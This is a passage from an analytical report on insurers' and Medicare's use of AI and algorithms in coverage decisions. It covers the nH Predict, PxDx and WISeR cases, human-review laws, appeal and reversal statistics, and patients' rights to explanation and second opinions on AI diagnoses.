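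Elkins's order of March 2026 gives the plaintiffs a chance to find out how the reviews worked. UnitedHealth has to produce documents about:

- how nH Predict works, and whether the company designed it to supplant physicians' decisions
- how much money the company expected to save on care after hospital stays
- what its internal AI Review Board concluded about the software
- government investigations into its use of AI for these decisions
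- the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care

The personnel records may matter most, because they could show whether the company penalised staff who departed from the predictions. The court refused to order production of the software's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. Without these, the plaintiffs will struggle to test the predictions' accuracy, but their contract claims are about who made the decisions.

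The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but comparing denial rates before and after 2019 cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes the company made, such as stricter instructions to its reviewers.

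UnitedHealth said it needed more time to assemble the records, and the deadline was extended by 30 days (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). On 1 September, Elkins let the company amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar suit over the same software in federal court in Kentucky.

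### Cigna and PxDx

The case against Cigna concerns bills for care patients have already received. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers it, and sends mismatches to a Cigna doctor. In their part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that these doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

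The lawsuit followed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors used the process to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 10,000 hours if the doctors had spent two minutes on each request.

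No doctor can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. But if Cigna covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and the bill lists a different one, a doctor may not need the records to see that the bill does not qualify as submitted. The question is whether checking the bill without the records counts as the medical review that Cigna promised. The plaintiffs point to policies under which a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

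Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims but let the case continue. Courthouse News explains that a ruling at this stage decides whether the claims are plausible, not whether they are true. The judge dismissed the claims of three patients because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their bills. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

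Her dismissal shows how hard it is for patients to challenge automated review. Patients knew that Cigna had refused to pay, but only Cigna knew which process it had used for each refusal. A patient could sue over software that played no part in her denial, and another might never suspect that the software was behind hers. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the two sides filed a joint stipulation asking for more time.

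### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, began testing it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections in the spine, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model and has hired a private technology company to review requests in each state.

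CMS has reason to want more checks on some of these services. According to an analysis by the health research group KFF, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, average Medicare spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

A doctor in a pilot state can skip the request for approval, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so patients cannot opt out of the review. If the company refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it as often as necessary, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The doctor can also provide the treatment after warning the patient that Medicare may not pay, and either of them can appeal if Medicare denies the claim.

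CMS requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. Approvals don't need this review, and CMS wants as many of them as possible to be automatic. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the company reviewing requests in Oklahoma, told KGOU (2026) that its AI cannot deny care and that "a specialized clinician" always makes the final decision on unclear cases. He told KFF Health News that the software gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval. This figure leaves out requests that the data do not support, so it is not an approval rate. It also implies that 12 percent of patients who qualify have to wait for a person to review their request.

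Doctors have described refusals that would be hard to explain if a clinician had read the file carefully. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the request for spinal surgery, citing numbness. Some doctors suspect that the AI invents facts, though Friese said he had not heard of that happening. If the company followed CMS's rule, a clinician reviewed the refusal for Webb's patient and either made the mistake or failed to notice that the software had.

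#### What the companies earn

CMS reimburses the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, but it pays WISeR companies a percentage of the savings. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, the companies can earn money for refusing a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria, as long as nobody overturns the refusal. According to the National Law Review, CMS calculates the savings by multiplying the number of unpaid requests by the average past payment for the service in that region. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the companies' share at up to 20 percent.

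If Medicare used to pay an average of $1,000 for a procedure and the company's share is 20 percent, the company earns $200 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. But it loses that payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal, and it has to process every resubmission at its own expense. CMS also audits the decisions, lowers payments to companies with poor quality scores and can expel a company that is often wrong.

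Records that EFF obtained suggest that the quality scores are a weak deterrent, because a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent. In the example, the company would still earn at least $180 for the refusal. The other penalties are stronger, but a company loses its payment only when someone successfully challenges the refusal. The threat of expulsion depends on how many cases CMS audits and whether it is willing to replace a company mid-pilot.

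#### What the approval rates show

CMS had not published comprehensive approval rates by June 2026, when a group of House members asked it for data. In a letter released by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), they asked how many peer-to-peer reviews involved a reviewer who was not a physician, how often those reviews reversed a refusal, and when CMS would publish its first audit. Two of the companies referred questions about their data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

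The most detailed figures for one state come from a Washington Post analysis, as reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). In Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved at first, and 84 percent were approved after human review. Out of 100 requests, reviewers would therefore have approved 22 of the 38 that were not approved at first, or 58 percent. If that is right, the Texas reviewers were not simply accepting the software's decisions. However, the patients' doctors may have supplied missing documents before the review, and the figures do not show whether the 16 remaining refusals were correct.

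EFF contrasts the Texas figures with a national approval rate of 92 percent in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is unfair because CMS chose the WISeR services on suspicion of waste, while Medicare Advantage plans require approval for many ordinary treatments. CMS would expect a lower approval rate if the pilot were working properly.

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. According to its case page, it wants the companies' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy, bias or invented facts, and any audits. Records released so far include status reports showing that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. EFF says important questions remain about the AI systems.

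According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), the records also include warnings from CMS to four of the six companies. CMS told Virtix that some of its decision letters were blank or incomplete, and that it had questions about the company's "denial patterns". Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all by late February. It blamed technical problems and said they had not affected its clinical reviews. But a doctor who receives a blank letter or no letter does not know which objection to answer.

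About a month before the launch in Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. This initially helped patients, but doctors there later complained of long waits for a response, and one reported that some cases had waited more than six weeks.

#### Care that nobody requested

Refusals are only part of the pilot's effect. A research letter covered in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months of 2026, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent relative to the other states, and visits for the other WISeR services fell by 19.5 percent. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said the team could not yet tell whether the missing care was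 wasteful or necessary.

Some of these patients were probably refused coverage. Others may have given up or gone elsewhere, or their doctors may have stopped offering the treatment. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher, told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas for his injections to avoid the approval process. CMS's rule does not protect a patient who never makes a request, because there is no refusal for a clinician to review.

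The US Government Accountability Office concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Hanson reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a proposal to repeal the pilot, which CMS plans to run through 2031.

### Laws that require a human reviewer

The rules for private insurers and Medicare Advantage plans resemble the one for WISeR, but some are more specific about how the reviewer must decide.

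| Rule | What the reviewer must do | What software may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (federal regulations and CMS guidance) | Review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it, with expertise suited to the service | Provide the only basis for ending a patient's care after a hospital stay |
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
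| Texas SB 815, in force since September 2025 | Make the decision to deny | Make that decision, "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | Review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgment | Serve as the only source the reviewer relies on |

The federal rule applies directly to the hip-fracture patient if she has a Medicare Advantage plan. In February 2024, CMS told these plans that they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end her care based on the prediction alone. They must also consider her medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The reviewer could still comply on paper by reading the prediction, looking briefly at the notes and writing that she no longer needs daily therapy.

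California's more detailed law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" used in these reviews, so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its process is not an algorithm. Insurers must also let the state inspect the tools. But state insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so the law does not protect many patients in California.

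Texas has the strictest wording, because it bars software from making even part of a denial. An insurer could still argue that software that only selects requests for review takes no part in the decision. California's ban on delay raises the same question. If software holds a valid request for three days until a doctor approves it, the patient has waited because of the software, but the insurer could say she was waiting for the human review the law requires.

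None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, and a regulator cannot tell from a signature whether the reviewer thought about the case. Computer logs would give better evidence, because they can record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. An average of 1.2 seconds per case would be hard to defend as individual review. A longer time would not prove that the reviewer read the file, because a file can be left open unread.

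Regulators could also compare how often each reviewer approves requests that the software has marked as doubtful. A reviewer who approves none of several thousand is either following the software or working with software that is almost never wrong. Independent clinicians could reassess a sample of those requests blind to find out which, just as experts could re-read a sample of flagged lung scans. This would cost more than checking logs, but it is the only one of these methods to measure whether patients wrongly lost coverage.

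None of these checks would catch an insurer that changed how many requests its software sends for review. In the example of the 1,000 patients, the number sent each month rose from 100 to 400, but the reviewers would still spend the same time on each file and deny the same share of them. To detect the change, a regulator would need the monthly number of requests sent to reviewers.

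## How often patients appeal automated decisions, and with what result

Insurers do not have to publish how many coverage requests their software sends to reviewers, but Medicare Advantage insurers must tell CMS how many requests they deny, how many of those denials patients or doctors appeal, and how many they then reverse. These counts are the main public evidence on whether the denials were right, and people often misread them.

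According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), Medicare Advantage insurers received 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent) in full or in part. In a partial denial, an insurer might approve 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (about 470,000), and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials (about 380,000).

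The reversal rate, meaning the share of appealed denials that end in a reversal, varies a great deal with the type of care and insurance:

| What the insurer or agency had denied | Period | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization | 2024 | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a skilled nursing facility | June 2024 | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a rehabilitation hospital | June 2024 | 43% |
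| Medicare Advantage, admission to a long-term care hospital | June 2024 | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization | 2022 | 28.7% |
| Medicaid managed care, non-urgent requests | 2025 | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace plans, non-urgent requests | 2025 | 43% |

The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which also gives a rate of 67 percent for Medicare Advantage. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7 percent. It covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrollment because insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received.

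### Nursing-facility denials

The figures for nursing facilities and hospitals come from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), who audits federal health programs. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that in June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of those denials and won 95 percent of those appeals.

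Half of the requests went through naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict and also works for other insurers. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of those requests. Insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials, according to a July letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Healthcare Dive attributes the overall reversal rate of 95 percent largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42 percent of the appeals. But the other insurers must have reversed about 92 percent of theirs to produce that average.

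When 99.7 percent of appeals over nursing-facility admission succeed, the appeals hardly work as a second review, and coverage after a denial depends mostly on whether somebody appeals. Even a successful appeal can delay the next stage of care. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* reports that patients often wait in hospital for five or six days while an insurer considers the appeal, and the extra days expose them to infections and falls.

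None of these counts shows whether AI played a part in the denial. The Medicare Rights Center quotes the news site STAT as saying that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs, but the 97 percent figure is weak evidence about that software. It is only two points above the average for all insurers, and it concerns patients whom insurers refused to admit, while the lawsuit over nH Predict is about stays that UnitedHealth allegedly cut short. The senators have asked the company how many patients appealed a notice ending their stay, how many won, and how many of the winners then received another notice.

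A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they use AI to approve or deny. Some insurers may not know how well their own tools work. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* says that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy or test the models for bias.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

With the Medicare Advantage figures rounded to 12 and 80 percent, 1,000 denials lead to 120 appeals and 96 reversals. Insurers therefore reverse 9.6 percent of all their denials. If the 880 denials that nobody appealed were wrong just as often as the others, 80 percent of all denials would be wrong. People quote both kinds of figure as the error rate, but the real one depends on two unknowns:

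share of denials that were wrong = 0.12 × a + 0.88 × u

Here a is the share of appealed denials that were wrong, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is 9.6 percent if u is zero, about 27 percent if u is 20 percent, and 80 percent if u is 80 percent. The estimate depends mostly on u, which appeals do not measure.

Appeals are also not a very good measure of how often denials are wrong. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a required document. The insurer may also uphold a wrong denial, and a high reversal rate can reflect a good appeals process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in Medicaid managed care or the ACA marketplace. HHS OIG has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason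 to look closely at appeals, and KFF says it may help explain why they reverse more denials.

Many of the denials that nobody appeals would probably be overturned on appeal. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, and the reversal rate stayed above 80 percent throughout. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases, the extra appeals should have lowered that rate, although the mix of denials may also have changed over those years. Doctors probably appeal the denials they expect to win, which would make the unappealed cases weaker.

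HHS OIG's 2022 report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimated the error rate without relying on appeals. Its reviewers sampled 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13 percent of such denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules.

That figure is far closer to 9.6 percent than to 80 percent, but it is old and covers all types of care, so the figure for nursing facilities today could be much higher. Missing documents may explain part of the gap between it and the reversal rate. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan, the insurer may be right to refuse the request and also right to approve it when the scan arrives. Whether that denial was wrong depends on whether we are judging how the reviewer handled the file or whether the patient qualified for the care, which is presumably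 what the patient cares about.

The claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate is based only on denials that patients appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, or 0.18 percent of all denials. These figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Because so few patients appealed, the 200 may also be very unusual cases.

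The 0.2 percent appeal rate is hard to reconcile with the federal data, in which people appealed 18 percent of nursing-facility denials. The rates could differ because ending a stay is a different decision from refusing admission, but a ninetyfold difference is large. The 0.2 percent figure is closer to the rate for ACA plans, where fewer than 1 percent of denials lead to an appeal, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*. If patients appealed 18 percent of nH Predict denials and won 90 percent of those appeals, about 16 percent of all the denials would have been reversed.

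### Who appeals, and why most people don't

In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, 21 percent said an insurer had denied them or a family member coverage for recommended care in the past year. About half of this group challenged the denial. Most of the others doubted a challenge would make a difference, were unsure they had the right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact.

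The survey's figure of one half is much higher than the 11.5 percent in Medicare Advantage. Respondents were younger, and they may have counted a complaint by phone as a challenge. They were also reporting only denials they knew about and remembered. A doctor who gets a refusal may order something else, and the patient might never learn of the refusal.

To appeal, a patient needs to understand the policy's fine print, gather medical records and cite relevant studies before a deadline (HealthWell Foundation, 2026). Oscar, a participant in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups, paid a bill for lab tests because he was too busy and too worried about his credit record to fight it. John, another participant, was relying on his physical therapist to reword the request. He thought that insurers "always give you an initial denial" to see who will fight it.

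Illness makes it harder to appeal a denial. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. Many nursing-home residents would struggle to appeal without help from a relative or the home's staff.

Patients also need time and money to dispute a denial. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate is suing UnitedHealth, had about 19 days of rehabilitation covered after he broke his leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A family without savings might have had to take him home long before a dispute was over. Among people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who had challenged a prior authorization denial and received an answer, nearly 80 percent had waited at least two weeks.

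Doctors can handle much of an appeal for a patient, but many don't. In an American Medical Association survey covered by Medical Economics (2026), 59 percent of physicians said they don't appeal because they expect to lose, based on past experience, 52 percent said they lack the staff time, and 49 percent said the patient's care cannot wait. In an earlier survey, reported in the AMA's *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*, only 20 percent of physicians said they always appeal.

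Medicare Advantage insurers reverse four in five appealed denials, so some of the doctors may be too pessimistic about their chances. But they also treat patients with other insurance, whose appeals succeed less often. Only 30 percent of the people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who challenged a prior authorization denial got the care their doctor had recommended. A quarter got approval for something different, and a third got nothing. Some appeals have almost no chance because the plan excludes the treatment. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* found that independent reviewers seldom reversed denials of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The most common reason for denial was that the doctor had prescribed the drug for an unapproved use.

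Insurers reverse a much larger share of denials when the care has already been given and a hospital or doctor is waiting to be paid. *Variation in medical claim denials* looked at bills for such care. Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 20.0 percent of inpatient claims, but the final denial rate was 8.3 percent, which means they reversed about 58 percent of their denials. The comparable share for prior authorization is about 9 percent. Some of the difference must come from hospitals correcting billing mistakes. But hospitals also have billing departments and lose money if they give up, while the loss from a denial in advance falls mainly on a sick person with no experience of appeals.

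### Software that writes the appeal

Several services now use AI to prepare appeals for patients. Claimable charges $50 per case and covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. The company restricts its software to a chosen set of medical studies, insurance law, past appeals and clinical policies to stop it from inventing facts. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, writes appeal letters for free.

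Claimable says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. In a 2022 survey by the political scientist Miranda Yaver, described in IBTimes UK's *Health Insurance Denied Your Claim?*, 52 percent of people who appealed won. The difference doesn't show that Claimable's software helps. The company produced its own figure, and it chose which treatments to cover, perhaps because appeals for them tend to succeed. Its users were also determined enough to look for such a service. A proper test would compare letters written with the software to ordinary ones in similar cases, ideally by assigning patients at random.

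Researchers have mostly studied the letters themselves. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write requests for kidney drugs in 29 invented scenarios and graded them for correctness and clinical reasoning. No insurer saw the letters, so the study did not test whether better letters win more approvals. Letter quality may matter less than one would hope. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which presents a collection of legal and medical texts for training such software, observes that some reviewers barely consider the letters.

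Moneywise describes a successful appeal that shows how hard it is to tell whether AI helped a patient win. The patient won coverage for a drug with a letter that AI had helped write. The insurer said a second outside physician had found a diagnosis in the patient's records that the physician on the first appeal had overlooked. The letter may have pointed the second physician to the diagnosis, or that physician may have read the file more carefully.

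The strongest result in this area concerns preventing denials. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* studied software that helped cancer clinics submit requests for radiation treatment. Insurers denied 63 of 2,403 requests made with it (2.6 percent), compared with 314 of 4,148 earlier requests (7.6 percent). Doctors prescribed the main types of treatment about as often as before, so they did not seem to be winning approvals by asking for less. Insurers' rules could have changed between the two periods, but the result suggests that many denials come from how a clinic fills in the request and have little to do with what the patient needs.

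#### Machines arguing with machines

Insurers can automate their side too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why prior authorization could become an AI ‘arms race’* reports that Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted in 2024 that "Their AI will deny our AI, and we'll go back and forth." Patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that could request authorization, approve or deny the request, appeal a denial and review the appeal, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. These filings do not show that the companies use the software or will use it in the future.

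Insurers would be under pressure to automate their review of appeals, though. If AI led people to appeal 50 percent of Medicare Advantage denials instead of 11.5 percent, insurers would receive about 2 million appeals a year instead of 470,000. They could hire more reviewers, approve more requests in the first place, or let software sort the appeals. Approving more requests would be best for patients who would otherwise be wrongly denied. If software sorted the appeals, a patient's letter might get no more human attention than the original request did.

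Easier appeals could also help patients whose requests were rightly denied. Jeff Levin-Scherz of Harvard's school of public health warned in the same article that AI could make it easier to request unnecessary treatment. The reversal rate would give some idea of how often this happens. If it stays near 80 percent as appeals increase, the denials that patients now accept are probably as weak as the ones they appeal. If it falls sharply, many of the new appeals probably have less merit, unless insurers have become stricter.

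### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

An appeal reviews one decision at a time, so it is a poor way to find a mistake in the formula behind thousands of decisions. Two lawsuits over Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, exposed such mistakes. The formulas were simpler than today's AI, but the patients had the same difficulty challenging them.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on answers from an assessment, and each group got a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and nobody could tell her why. According to Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018), litigation revealed that the company that installed the software had coded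 cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, and had used a version that did not account for diabetes.

Dobbs could not have found the coding error by appealing, because she could see only her own answers and hours. A hearing officer would have had the same trouble, because the algorithm appeared to have worked as intended. Finding the error took lawyers who could question the state's witnesses under oath.

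The patients won in court on procedural grounds, but none of the rulings decided how many hours of help Dobbs needed. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not properly explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order barring the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In 2018, a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Arkansas later adopted a different assessment system.

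The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerned adults with developmental disabilities whose care budgets fell when the state changed its formula. The state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it until the court ordered it to. Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who brought the case, said in a 2017 interview with the organisation that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as unusable and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 the court held that the budget system violated the patients' constitutional right to fair procedure, known as due process. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new system.

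This case lasted about five years, and the patients had free lawyers and a constitutional right to due process. That right binds state agencies but generally not private companies, so the families suing UnitedHealth have only their contract claims left.

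## Rights to an explanation, a second opinion and a challenge to a diagnosis

When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, it sends the patient instructions for appealing, but a diagnosis comes with none. A patient can tell her doctor that she disagrees, although she may not know what to dispute if software helped produce the diagnosis.

Contestability is a patient's practical ability to question an AI-shaped decision and have it reconsidered. It differs from consent, because a patient who agreed to the use of AI may still have good reason to challenge the result. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a right to disagree is useless on its own. To contest a diagnosis effectively, a patient needs to know what data about her the system used, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the system and the clinicians divided the work.

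### What a patient with a lung nodule would need to know

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes software that finds a nodule (a small lump) on a patient's lung scan and puts the probability of cancer at 87 percent. The radiologist sees this score and a heat map of the parts of the image the software focused on. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises she cannot say.

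Ploug and Holm list 13 pieces of information that a patient might need. The answers in the table are invented to fit this case.

| What she can contest | What she needs to know | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of data used | The scan and her smoking history |
| | 2. Sources of the data | The hospital's scanner and an old note from her family doctor |
| Bias | 3. Training data | Scans of 40,000 people, mostly heavy smokers |
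| | 4. Who labelled the training data | Two radiologists, without biopsy results |
| | 5. Tests for bias | By sex and age, but not by ethnicity |
| Performance | 6. Accuracy | Finds 90 of 100 cancers; wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless nodules |
| | 7. How the developer measured it | On 2,000 scans from another country |
| | 8. Main reasons for the result | The nodule's size and irregular edge, and her smoking |
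| | 9. Alternative diagnoses | A scar from an infection, 9 percent; a harmless growth, 4 percent |
| | 10. What would change the diagnosis | No growth on a second scan three months later |
| Division of labour | 11. The AI's part | Marked the nodule and scored it |
| | 12. The clinicians' part | A radiologist saw the score, read the scan and recommended a biopsy |
| | 13. Who is legally responsible | The hospital |

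The patient can contribute most by checking the data, because she knows her own history. Suppose the old note says she smokes heavily when she has never smoked. Suppose also that 30 percent of nodules in heavy smokers are cancer, compared with 5 percent in people who have never smoked, and that the software combined the 30 percent with the scan findings to estimate an 87 percent probability of cancer, or odds of about 6.7:1. Correcting the note lowers the starting odds from 3:7 to 1:19, about an eighth of what they were. If the scan is equally informative for smokers and non-smokers, the final odds fall by the same factor, to about 0.8:1, or 45 percent. Her doctor might still want a biopsy at 45 percent, but would have less reason to go straight to surgery.

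Patients can rarely detect bias by themselves. Ploug and Holm cite a study which found that correcting the racial bias in a widely used prediction algorithm would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5. No patient could have discovered this bias from her own score, just as Tammy Dobbs could not have found the coding error that affected her home-care hours in Arkansas.

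Ploug and Holm suggest that a hospital could sometimes test for bias in an individual case by changing the input and seeing whether the result changes. This would be easy for a recorded smoking history but much harder for ethnicity, because a scan has no ethnicity field to edit.

Ploug and Holm say it makes little sense for a patient to contest a diagnosis just because the software is sometimes wrong. Besides information about the software's performance, she needs items 8 to 10, which cover what else her doctors could have considered. Item 12 should probably include whether the radiologist read the scan before or after seeing the score, since the experiments on wrong advice suggest that a radiologist who sees the score first may not judge the scan independently.

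Ploug and Holm think most patients will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, so doctors would not have to go through all 13 items with everyone. They would only have to tell every patient that they had used advice from an AI. Developers and hospitals would still need to have the other answers ready, and hospitals would have to train staff to help patients judge whether they have grounds for a challenge. Ploug and Holm accept that this will cost money.

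They present the list as a minimum for health care, where everyone is supposed to act in the patient's interest. They think people could reasonably demand more where interests conflict, as in lending. Insurers' coverage decisions seem closer to lending in this respect, but patients currently learn least about those decisions.

### Whether explanations help patients

Ploug and Holm argue that contestability doesn't restrict which AI systems a hospital can use, because nobody has to retrace a system's calculations. This is true of most items on the list, but item 8 requires the main reasons behind a result, which current software is bad at supplying.

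According to Ankolekar, a heat map shows which part of an image the software relied on but not how it interpreted that part. In the lung case, the map would presumably highlight the nodule, which would not tell the patient why the score was 87 percent instead of 40. Other methods rank the variables that mattered most without showing how they interacted. As with the explanations given to clinicians, both kinds of explanation can sound plausible while misstating how the model works, so a patient who relies on one may dispute reasoning that the software never used. If an irregular edge is given as the reason for the score and a second doctor finds the edge smooth, the patient still does not know whether the 87 percent was wrong.

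Clinicians often can't fill this gap because they usually receive a score and a recommendation without the reasoning. Ankolekar adds that a clinician who has deferred to the software may present its conclusion to the patient as an independent assessment. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not protect clinicians from biased predictions. There is little reason to expect patients, who know less medicine, to do better with the same explanations.

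Ankolekar reports that between 22 and 58 percent of people in the EU have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. More technical detail may make this worse, because patients who feel overloaded tend to defer to the doctor. This evidence is indirect because it concerns clinicians and health information in general, not patients who received an explanation of an AI result.

Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how certain its recommendation is in practical terms, what its main limitations are, and what the alternatives are. The lung patient might hear, "The software suggests a biopsy. About 87 out of 100 nodules with this score turn out to be cancer. The software is less reliable for people who have never smoked. We could also repeat the scan in three months."

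She could use that explanation without knowing how the model works. It overlaps with Ploug and Holm's items on performance, bias and alternatives, and leaves out item 8. But she can rely on the second sentence only if somebody has checked that 87 percent of such nodules really are cancer, and medical AI systems tend to be overconfident. If nobody has checked the score, a clear explanation of it would mislead her more than a confusing one. Ankolekar proposes measuring success by whether patients can answer questions about these points after the appointment, which would test their understanding but not the score's accuracy.

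### A right to a second opinion

A patient does not have to understand the software to ask someone else to look at the scan. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue as follows:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased decisions.
3. Informed consent and a right to refuse AI protect patients from this harm less effectively than a second opinion does.
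4. A second opinion is an effective protection against some of the harm.
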